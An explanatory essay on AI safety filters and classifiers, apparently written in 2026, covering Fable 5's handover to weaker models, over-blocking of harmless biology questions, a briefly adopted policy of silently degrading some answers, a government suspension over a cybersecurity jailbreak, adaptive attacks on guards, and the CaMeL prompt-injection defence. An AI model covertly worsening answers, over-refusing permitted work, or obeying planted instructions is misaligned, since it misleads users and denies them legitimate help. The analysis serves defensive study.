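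Some newer guards write out an analysis before giving their verdict, which gives attackers another way to disrupt them. *From Shield to Target* (June 2026) reports that hidden text in a web page could keep such guards reasoning without reaching a verdict. This used 13 to 63 times the normal computing power per check and left less for other agents on the same system. A guard that outputs only a label avoids this problem but loses whatever accuracy the written reasoning would have added. An operator could instead let the guard reason up to a fixed length and pass on only the label, but would then have to decide how to handle requests when the guard reaches the limit without a verdict.

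## What happens after a filter fires

However accurate a filter is, its operator has to decide what users receive when it flags something. When Thomas Sepez proposed removing the XSS Auditor, he wrote that after a detection "there's nothing good to do". Chrome had tried both removing the suspect script and blocking the whole page, and each had caused harm of its own. Operators of language models have more options. In June 2026 Anthropic tried two of them on the same model and apologised for one within two days.

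### Six possible responses

Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot for a table of the medicines most dangerous in overdose, with doses, to train new staff. A filter for self-harm flags the request. The system could block the request and show her an error message. It could remove the dose column and show the rest, or give a limited safe answer, such as advice on storing these medicines and the number of a poisons helpline. It could pass the request to a weaker model, which would write the whole table but might make more mistakes. It could worsen the answer without telling her, so that the table looks complete but is vague or wrong. Or it could answer normally and log the exchange for review.

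| Response | What an attacker learns | What an honest user loses | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the answer | That the filter fired | The whole answer | No hidden errors, but an automated job may halt |
| Remove part of it | Roughly which part triggered the filter | That part | The rest may mislead or stop working |
| Give a limited safe answer | Often that the filter fired | The detail | Small if the answer states its limits |
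| Hand over to a weaker model | That the filter fired, if there is a notice | Some quality | More ordinary mistakes |
| Alter the answer silently | Little at first | Quality, without knowing it | Any answer might be deliberately worse |
| Log it for review | Nothing at the time | Some privacy | None |

Silent alteration is the most dangerous response for the pharmacist. An error message means she spends an hour with a reference book, but wrong doses on a training sheet could injure a patient. Removing part of an answer carries a similar risk if the system doesn't mark the gap. Anyone can see that a table has no doses, but a program missing one function may still run, as web pages did when the Auditor removed one of their scripts.

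A limited safe answer works best when the harmful part is a detail most people don't need. An attacker can also learn less from it than from an error message, because the model might have written something equally general without a filter. For the same reason, an honest user may not realise that a fuller answer was available.

Logging does not alter the answer, but it lets the first harmful answer through. It therefore works better against harm that builds up over many requests than against harm that a single answer can cause. Operators can combine it with any of the other responses. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days to find attacks spread over many requests and to identify false alarms. The company says it does not train models on this data and records every time a person looks at it.

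### Handing over to a weaker model

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When one of these classifiers fired in Anthropic's apps, the request went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic called this a far better experience than a refusal. Developers whose programs called Fable 5 directly got only a refusal unless they set up the handover themselves.

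The safety argument for this design is that a flagged request gets no more help than Opus 4.8, which was already on general sale, could give. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports results from ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Without filters, the model behind Fable 5 reached 10.75 of 16 milestones on average, and Opus 4.8 reached 5.56. Fable 5's filters fired in 407 of 410 attempts.

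The filters fired after 27 turns on average, so the stronger model had usually done some work by then, though that work was probably of limited value to an attacker. Anthropic also ran a set of cybersecurity tests with Fable 5 set to block flagged requests instead of handing them over, and reported that the model made no progress on the tests.

The handover made little difference in ordinary programming. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters, scored 80.3%. The difference was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, where Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88%. A filter fired in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts there, and Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% working alone, finished those.

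Fable 5 lost more on that test than the overall gap between the two models would predict. Opus 4.8 scored 5.3 points below Mythos 5, so giving it about a fifth of the attempts should have lowered Fable 5's score by about 1.1 points, but the score fell by 3.7. Opus 4.8 may be unusually weak at the kind of task that triggers the filters, or changing models halfway through a task may cause failures. Some of the difference may be chance, since the test has only 89 tasks.

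The handover also has smaller drawbacks. According to Anthropic's help page, the rest of the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back, which may set off the same filter because the original request is still in the conversation. Users can turn the handover off, but then a block pauses the conversation. If the weaker model's own filters also block the request, the user gets no answer.

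To discourage coordinated attacks on its filters, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. It does this only for biology, distillation and AI development, where it measures the fewest false alarms. That limits the unfairness, but an honest customer can still pay for a filter's mistake.

### How often harmless requests set off the filters

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards fired in less than 5% of sessions. The figure includes correct blocks as well as false alarms, and it averages over users with very different needs. A tax lawyer might never trigger a filter, while a biology student might trigger one every day.

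A small anonymous test from June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives an idea of how uneven the burden was. The tester gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, 15 in each of eight subjects. Fable 5's filters blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine, but none in computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

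The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the tester chose. The filters blocked four more questions in school biology than in virology, a gap the tester also stressed, but with only 15 questions in each subject, it could well be chance. The school biology result is still informative on its own. It shows the filter working as intended, since Anthropic chose to hand over most requests about biology and chemistry.

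The tester ran the questions through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the blocked ones returned errors instead of answers from Opus 4.8. The tester warned that one such error could halt a larger automated job. Some users therefore got the harshest response, even though Anthropic had designed a milder one.

Complaints came from inside the company too. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests stopped some users' sessions partway through a task.

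In August 2026, Anthropic released the new biology classifier, which cut biology handovers by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and give doctors and nurses more help with clinical work. The 85% covers all biology handovers, including correct ones, so it doesn't measure the fall in the false-alarm rate. For every 100 handovers before, about 15 would remain, and outsiders can't tell how many of those would be harmless.

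Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Its main reasons for rerouting these requests are that its tests suggested Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere, and that useful and harmful research can look the same. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and those who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to present their work as such research.

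A more accurate classifier can distinguish a question about giraffes from one about viruses, but it can't identify a user's purpose from a request that doesn't state or imply it. Rules about who gets access are more useful for such requests. Anthropic now runs a verification programme that gives life scientists access to its models with more permissive biology filters.

### The safeguard that users could not see

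Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, which covered requests for help developing the most advanced language models, for instance by building training systems or designing AI chips. According to the system card's original description, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well and without notifying users. Anthropic would weaken the answers by changing the prompt, shifting the model's internal activity or slightly adjusting its parameters.

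Anthropic published the policy, but nobody could tell when it applied to them. In the same document, Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers who might build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted to stop the developers most willing to ignore that ban. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* infers that the company was especially concerned about rivals in China.

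Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Together, these figures imply a large effect on a few customers. If those organisations sent average amounts of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, Anthropic would have been worsening at least 30% of the answers they received. They were probably heavy users, which would make the share lower, but still far above 0.03%.

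Several researchers objected to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, told his followers it was "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way, Goldman reports. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself. He pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the research it was obstructing elsewhere, which would increase the imbalance of power.

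Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. It revised the system card on 11 June to record the change. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visibility but wanted the company to drop the whole category. The change also did not address Howard's objection.

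In the apology, which Willison quotes, Anthropic also explained why it had chosen secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false alarms. Anthropic now called this "the wrong tradeoff".

The original reasoning makes some sense. If attackers can't probe a filter's boundary, the operator needs less of a safety margin and can set the boundary closer to what it wants to stop. Anthropic evidently expected the change to have drawbacks, because its spokesperson warned of more false alarms while the company refined its classifiers.

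However, silence would probably have been least effective against its intended targets. A company that trains large models routinely measures how fast its systems run, so it has a good chance of noticing bad advice, while a student or a small laboratory is less able to check. Silence could therefore have misled honest users for longer than determined rivals, particularly once the policy was public and rivals knew to test the answers.

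Secrecy also gives users reason to doubt answers that weren't altered. If they know that a company may secretly worsen some replies, they can't tell an ordinary mistake from a deliberate one. According to Goldman, developers had complained earlier that year about unannounced changes that they said made Claude Code worse.

Worsening a model's answers in a controlled way is also technically difficult. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in the model, although the company launched a later version.

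### Whether a handover avoids the choice

An operator who sends flagged requests to a weaker model still has to decide whether to tell the user. An attacker learns as much from a notice as from a refusal. Without a notice, users would at least get the weaker model's normal answer rather than a deliberately degraded one. But customers would pay for one model and get another, and researchers trying to measure Fable 5 would unknowingly measure a mixture of two models.

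The handover makes it much easier for an operator to show a notice and keep a wide safety margin, provided most people caught by mistake still get a good answer. A student with the giraffe question would lose almost nothing if Opus 4.8 answered it. Silent alteration spares most users any interruption but can seriously mislead a few, whereas a visible handover mildly inconveniences many more people. The visible handover seems clearly better whenever somebody will act on the answer, because a user who knows about the switch can check the result or go elsewhere.

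Sepez's remark is too pessimistic for many language-model filters. Chrome had no safer version of a web page to show after its filter fired, but an AI company can often produce a second answer. The company can also review the exchange later, which a browser maker could not do for other people's websites.

How well it works to hand a request to a weaker model depends on what that model can do. The handover denies an attacker the stronger model's extra ability, but an honest user loses the same ability after a false alarm. It works well when harmful requests need that ability and the harmless ones caught with them do not, as with school biology. Research on new drugs is a harder case, because the abilities that would help a legitimate laboratory are largely the ones that Anthropic wants to keep from a weapons programme.

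The operator also needs a fallback model that is weak in the subject the filter covers. According to Anthropic's help page, biology and AI development requests now go to Opus 5, while offensive cybersecurity requests still go to the older Opus 4.8, probably because Opus 5 is better at hacking. As general-purpose models improve, operators will have to keep older models running as fallbacks, put stricter filters on the newer ones, or go back to refusing requests.

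## How filters create false confidence

Handing a request to a weaker model only helps if the filter flags the request. People who rely on a filter are relying on the tests behind it, and they can easily develop false confidence by expecting more from the filter than those tests support. This can happen with good filters as well as bad ones. A filter that everyone knows is weak doesn't create false confidence, but a strong filter can if people count on it to stop something nobody tested it against.

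### Developers, buyers and the public

Developers may leave a flaw unfixed because a filter seems to cover it. Google's security team found this when it tried to persuade colleagues to fix bugs that the XSS Auditor had apparently stopped. Something similar could happen with a travel company's booking assistant that can read every customer's records but only needs one customer's at a time. If a filter checks the assistant's replies for other people's details, the broad access looks acceptable and nobody restricts it. Customers' privacy then depends on a filter that sometimes misses things.

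Other dangerous abilities are harder to remove. A model that is good at repairing software is also good at finding flaws in it, so the developer has to decide whether the filters are strong enough for a public release. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Relying on a filter this way is reasonable if tests support it, but the model still has the dangerous ability if the filter fails.

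Buyers who see only a public benchmark score can expect too much from a guard. The most accurate guard in Young's comparison did far worse on new prompts than on public ones.

Regulators, journalists and the public may take "blocked" to mean "impossible". Bloomberg's headline *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is an example, although the article itself correctly explains that the model has these capabilities and that guardrails block their use. Anthropic came close to the same mistake in its June announcement when it wrote that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities" because of its safeguards, which is true only while the safeguards hold.

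### Why fixed tests flatter a filter

Evaluators often test filters on a fixed set of attacks, usually published ones. These tests take little effort to run and repeat, and they are useful for checking that an update hasn't made a filter worse. But suppose a filter stops 98 out of 100 published attacks. A real attacker will use one of the two that work, or change one of the others until it works too. The 98% figure is accurate for the published attacks, but it overstates how well the filter protects against attackers who adapt.

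Publication also makes a test easier over time, because developers train their filters on known attacks.

Adaptive testing avoids these problems by using attackers who know the defence and adjust to it. Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows how a system works, but many developers of language-model defences have not tested them under that assumption. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences adaptively and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

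Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested whether each defence could fail at all, not how much effort it would take to defeat, so the 90% doesn't predict what ordinary criminals would achieve. They allowed the attackers plenty of computing power, and in the automated tests of filters they also supplied the filter's confidence score, which outsiders often can't get. But the results show that the original figures reflected the weakness of the attacks more than the strength of the defences.

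Even a thorough adaptive test cannot prove that a filter is secure. A failed attack is stronger evidence of security when more effort went into it. A useful report therefore states who attacked the filter, for how long and with what access. Nasr and colleagues also recommend including human testers, because people still find weaknesses that automated attacks miss.

A smaller experiment shows how much results from the two kinds of test can differ. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) trained a probe on the internal activity of a small open model. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, the probe scored the harmful one higher 93% of the time. But it blocked none of 300 prompts from an attacker that adjusted to it. On a second model with stronger safety training, the same kind of attack failed to get past the probe for 48 of 100 requests.

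The choice of attacker affects a safeguard's test results as much as the choice of model. In the same study, a guard model held one automated attack to a 3% success rate, but a different attack succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a measurement of strength applies only to the combination of safeguards, attacker and model tested.

The low miss rate of Cunningham and colleagues' probe calls for the same caution, though their bug bounty did test the finished system adaptively.

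### What one score leaves out

Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. *SoK*, a review of jailbreak guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), describes a fragmented field in which developers often design and test filters for their own narrow purposes. Most evaluations focus on how many attacks a filter stops in a particular benchmark and often ignore how many harmless requests it blocks and how much delay and computing it adds.

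Wang and colleagues ran the same tests on nine guards. Some guards can check either the request or the answer, so there were 13 versions. The researchers ranked the versions by an average of five measures: how many attacks succeeded, how many got past the guard itself, the added delay, the extra memory and the false alarms. The table shows four of the 13 versions, each protecting Llama 3 8B, a small open model.

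| Guard | Attacks that succeeded, average of nine types | Success of the most effective attack | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 91% | |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 91% | 1 |
| Llama Guard, checking answers | 22.5% | 96% | 2 |
| WildGuard, checking answers | 15.8% | 95% | 4 |
| GuardReasoner, checking requests | 13.5% | 92% | 13 |

The guard with the lowest average attack success rate ranked last because it was slow, needed a lot of memory and caused more false alarms than most. Prompt Guard ranked first because it is small and fast, although on average almost 60% of the attacks got past it. A company with little computing power might reasonably choose Prompt Guard, but a buyer who assumed that the top guard was the safest would have misread the ranking.

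The averages also hide the guards' results against the most effective attack, which adapted over several turns of conversation. None of the four guards in the table reduced its success rate, and the small increases may be chance, since this test used only 100 harmful requests. Only one of the 13 versions brought the rate below 85%, and 64% of the attacks still succeeded against it.

A low success rate may also be due to the model rather than the guard. Zhang and colleagues found that, on one set of 315 harmful questions, only 4.4% of attempts succeeded with Prompt Guard in place, but the guard had let every question through and the rate was the same without it.

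Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and counted only a 5 as a success, so they recorded an answer graded 4 as a successful defence. *JailMeter* (2026) requires a complete answer to the original harmful question. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six widely used grading systems, attributes much of the difficulty in comparing papers to these differing definitions. The same answers could therefore make a filter look better or worse depending on the definition used.

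False-alarm rates don't transfer well either. Alotaibi and Ahmed set a threshold to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, and the same threshold blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their main benchmark. Those prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones, so they were unusually hard to classify. A security firm's ordinary prompts might also resemble harmful ones, and the firm would then learn little from a supplier's promise of a 1% false-alarm rate.

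### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement about how much one bypass mattered took Anthropic's best models offline for almost three weeks.

At the launch on 9 June, Anthropic called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the company said more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. It also acknowledged that complete resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

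The qualifications were easy to miss. SecurityWeek reported that independent testers had also failed to find "critical bypasses". Yet *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic's own documentation described a jailbreak by the UK's AISI. The institute had developed it within hours for single exchanges and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. Anthropic evidently did not count it as universal. Both statements can be true, but a reader who missed the word "universal" would have believed that nobody had bypassed the filters.

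Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Their report reached the US government. CNAS writes that when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access, the Commerce Department intervened.

On the afternoon of 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. It used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may sell abroad, and CNAS says this was their first use against an AI model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

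Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, described the bypass as potential, narrow and "non-universal". The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that a general standard of recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments". According to CNAS, the administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

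Anthropic had also shown the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris went further than Anthropic. She considered the behaviour defensive work that security teams do every day, not a bypass. She thought Anthropic could not remove it without making the model worse at repairing software. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

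Anthropic later tested its claim about other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Even so, the company trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

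### A scale for bypasses

Neither side had an agreed measure of how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

A bypass receives points on four criteria. Capability gain is how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. Breadth is how many different attacks it helps with. Ease of weaponisation is how little work it takes to turn the bypass into an attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn of it. The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass gets a 0.

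The Amazon bypass would presumably score 0, because Anthropic says every model it tested could write the same demonstration. A company that helps design the scale and then scores its own products has an obvious interest in the result. CNAS proposes similar criteria but would have government agencies reproduce and assess each bypass.

The baseline for capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that helps a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but it would score 0 today because every scanner now detects the flaw. This scoring is sensible for a single flaw that people have had time to fix, but less reassuring for a general ability. If several companies release equally dangerous models, a bypass of any one adds little to what attackers can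 already get from the others.

Such a scale could still make it harder to confuse "blocked" with "impossible", because it treats bypasses as expected events that differ in severity. But the wording still needs care. Anthropic says in its documentation for the later Fable 5.1 that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" means the same there as on the draft scale, the statement does not rule out bypasses at lower levels.

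### What "over 99%" means

Anthropic was able to respond to a known bypass within a few weeks, which is much better than leaving it open. But the figure for the new classifier covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a different technique or a version of the same one adapted to the new filter.

Anthropic did not publish the number of trials. A tester who sees no misses needs about 300 independent trials to be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1%. The announcement also does not describe how much the trials varied, and 300 nearly identical requests would be much weaker evidence than 300 different ones.

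A 1% miss rate can also mean less protection than it seems to against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a filter blocks 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker's chance of getting through at least once is about 10% after ten attempts, 50% after 69 and 63% after a hundred. Real attempts are not independent. Repeating a request that the filter reliably blocks achieves nothing, while an attacker who learns from each block may succeed sooner. Simon Willison wrote of an Anthropic safeguard in May 2025 that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade". He was discussing prompt injection, where one success can be enough to steal a person's data.

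That verdict is probably too harsh for the Fable 5 classifier. Anthropic says that when the technique gets through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Other safeguards also remain in place, and someone who triggers the filter dozens of times risks losing their account.

Anthropic described the behaviour in Amazon's report as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". If that is right, the classifier is over 99% effective at stopping something mostly harmless, and a large share of its extra blocks are false alarms. Moussouris made this complaint after the model returned, criticising "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false alarms, so customers can't tell how much ordinary work they lost.

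### Overconfidence or overreaction

The evidence that the bypass was minor is fairly good, but most of it comes from one side. Anthropic ran the comparison with other models, and Moussouris read the report at Anthropic's invitation, although she told The Atlantic the company was not paying her. The directive did not explain the security concern in any detail. Two weeks later, CNAS still described the severity as contested.

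The most telling evidence comes from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI systems. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the filter whose bypass had led to the suspension.

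The government has a reasonable defence. Officials had heard for months that models of this class could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than almost any human expert. When a trusted company first reports a way past such a model's safeguards, nobody knows whether it is an isolated gap or the first sign of a much larger one. A suspension that can end after three weeks may prevent criminals from getting an attack method that nobody can take back.

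That argument supports a short pause better than it supports this directive. The order also covered Mythos 5, which was available only to approved partners and had fewer safeguards by design, so a hole in Fable 5's filter was no reason to withdraw Mythos 5. Suspending the models also created security risks. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Mozilla had used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, which it then fixed. Defenders who lose such a tool find fewer flaws, and attackers may find some of the ones they miss first.

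The case looks more like an overreaction to one bypass than proof that Anthropic trusted its filters too much. The company had warned that bypasses would occur, and had combined the filters with monitoring and a wide safety margin. By its account, the Amazon technique got into that margin but not past it.

False confidence may still have contributed to the overreaction. People who believe a filter makes something impossible will see the first bypass as a complete failure, while those who expect occasional misses will ask what the attacker gained. But it isn't clear that officials believed the filter was perfect. Axios, which Willison quotes, attributed the dispute partly to personality clashes. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether objective security concerns were behind it at all.

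### Useful but incomplete

An incomplete filter can still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues got past every filter they tested, but they still called such filters "useful", though "limited", because the filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

How reliable a filter must be depends on what the operator decides to do because of it. A filter that catches 90% of insults makes a discussion forum more pleasant, and the insults it misses do limited damage. But a 90% catch rate would be a poor reason to publicly release a model that could help design a weapon. Before releasing such a model, the operator needs to know how well the filter withstands a determined expert and what else would stop an attack that the filter missed.

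The designers of the XSS Auditor warned developers in 2010 not to depend mainly on their filter. Some did anyway, so a warning does not seem to be enough. The travel company would do better to decide which records its assistant can read as if there were no filter, before switching the filter on. An attack that the filter missed would then expose much less, and the company could be reasonably safe without knowing the exact miss rate.

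## Allowlists compared with denylists

The travel company uses an allowlist when it decides in advance which records its assistant can read. The assistant can open only those records, so the company doesn't have to predict what an attacker will ask for. Security engineers often recommend allowlists instead of filters that search for bad content.

### What the argument assumes

The usual argument for allowlists is that nobody can list every bad input, but acceptable inputs are sometimes few enough to list. When they are, a system should permit only those inputs.

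There is good evidence that bad inputs can't all be listed. People found new ways past the XSS Auditor for nine years. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) calls inspecting prompts for attacks an arms race that "invites a fresh evasion for every detector". Even a learned classifier lets through most inputs it doesn't recognise.

Whether a developer can list the acceptable inputs depends on the application. A developer can define valid dates, room types and guest numbers for a hotel's booking form in an afternoon, but nobody could list all the acceptable questions people might ask a chatbot.

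A denylist lets unforeseen input through, which may be a miss, while an allowlist blocks it, which may be a false alarm. Operators usually hear about false alarms because customers complain, but a successful attacker keeps quiet. However, an allowlist is only practical if the operator can tolerate the false alarms, and an unpredictable task may produce a great many.

The argument also depends on the often unstated assumption that everything on the allowlist is safe and will stay safe. The best evidence on this comes from websites, many of which adopted an allowlist against the attack the Auditor was meant to stop.

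### Content Security Policy

Content Security Policy (CSP) is the standard Microsoft cited when it retired its own XSS filter. A website sends the browser a policy with each page, and the policy can list the sites the page may load scripts from. The garden centre could permit scripts from its own server and its map provider. If an attacker got a script into the search heading, the browser would refuse to run it, because such a policy also blocks scripts written directly into the page.

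In the main study of how well this worked, *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google searched an index of about 100 billion web pages on more than a billion hosts (named servers such as www.example.org). They found 26,011 distinct policies, used on about 1.7 million hosts. An attacker who had found an XSS flaw could easily bypass 94.72% of these policies, and 99.34% of the hosts with a policy got no protection against XSS from it.

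Those figures make allowlists look worse than they are. About a million of the hosts belonged to five shopping platforms, so a few bad policies account for much of the 99.34%. Most of the other failures came from sites that had not really forbidden anything by default. Before a site can block scripts written into its pages, its developers have to move their own scripts out of those pages, which can mean rewriting large parts of the site. CSP has a setting that permits scripts written into pages, and 87.63% of the policies meant to stop XSS used it without any further safeguard, which removed the protection.

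The 2,437 policies that avoided this setting and other obvious mistakes are a fairer test. Weichselbaum and colleagues could still bypass 51.05% of them, mostly because of a site on the allowlist. Such a site typically hosted a library or data service that would run an outsider's instructions. These services were harmless on their own, so their owners had no reason to change them. Of the 15 most commonly listed sites, 12 allowed a complete bypass, and several of those belonged to Google. The automated check covered only a few kinds of weakness, so the true share of unsafe policies was probably higher.

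An allowlist is therefore only as safe as everything on it, and long lists suffer most. Suppose each listed site independently has a 5% chance of hosting something unsafe. The chance that all n sites are safe is

0.95ⁿ

That is 95% for one site, 54% for 12 and 8% for 50. The real lists did much worse. The median policy in the study listed 12 sites, and the researchers could get around 94.8% of policies of that length. Very short lists were still quite safe.

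Allowlists also need frequent upkeep. Google introduced one for Google Maps Activities in February 2015 and had to make five major changes to it that year as the software around it changed. The list grew to 15 long entries, at least one of them unsafe. An entry can also become unsafe even if the list stays the same. Roth, Barron and colleagues, in *Complex Security Policy?*, followed 10,000 popular domains through the Internet Archive and found that outsiders could bypass apparently secure lists through domain names that had expired or been mistyped.

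### Approving scripts instead of sites

Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended listing individual scripts instead of whole sites. The server generates a new random token, called a nonce, for every page. It puts the token in the policy and on each approved script, and the browser runs only scripts with the matching token. An attacker can't guess the token, so an injected script doesn't run.

This is still an allowlist, but the website no longer has to trust everything on another server. Scripts often load further scripts, which would lack the token, so the researchers proposed a setting that extends a trusted script's permission to the scripts it loads. Google Maps Activities already had tokens on its scripts and switched to the new policy without any rewriting. Google had not needed to change that policy by the time the study appeared.

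Tokens don't help if the attacker's text ends up inside a script that already has a token, or if a trusted script builds the address of another script from untrusted text. The researchers who proposed the design expected tokens to stop a large majority of attacks, but they were forecasting rather than measuring, based on hundreds of XSS bugs in Google's own records.

Chrome later added Trusted Types, which deals with DOM-based flaws. When it is on, browser functions that can turn text into code reject ordinary text and accept only values produced by conversion functions that the site's developers have approved. Reviewers can then concentrate on a few conversion functions instead of checking every line that handles text. A conversion function that returns its input unchanged would still let an attack through.

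Tokens and Trusted Types work because a web developer knows which scripts belong on a page. An AI assistant's developer usually doesn't know what users will ask for, so somebody has to write the list of acceptable actions after the request arrives.

### CaMeL and one email

CaMeL is a defence against prompt injection that draws up such a list for each request. Debenedetti and colleagues described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models and let only one of them read untrusted text.

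Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL with a simple example. A user asks her assistant to find Bob's address in her latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A planning model receives the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program with three steps: fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address, and send the reminder to that address.

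2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the text as untrusted.

3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and looks for the address. The interpreter accepts its answer only if it has the form of an email address.

4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.

5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the rules for that action. If the recipient is one the user already trusts, it sends the reminder. Otherwise it can ask her to approve the address.

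Now suppose a stranger wrote the email and included an instruction to forward all her messages to him. The program has no forwarding step, and the planning model never reads the instruction, so the instruction can't add one. The stranger might still trick the second model into returning his address as Bob's. Willison's original design had this weakness, but in CaMeL the check in the last step should catch the false address.

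The system doesn't need to recognise the stranger's text as an attack. Rewording the text doesn't help him add a step, though it might help him get past a classifier. However, this protects only actions. If the user had asked for a summary of the email, planted text could still make the summary wrong. CaMeL also doesn't check the user's own requests, so it can't replace a filter that blocks weapons advice.

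### How many tasks survive

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, which combines planted attacks with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging software. The CaMeL paper says the defence "effectively solves" this benchmark, but that prompt injection as a whole remains unsolved.

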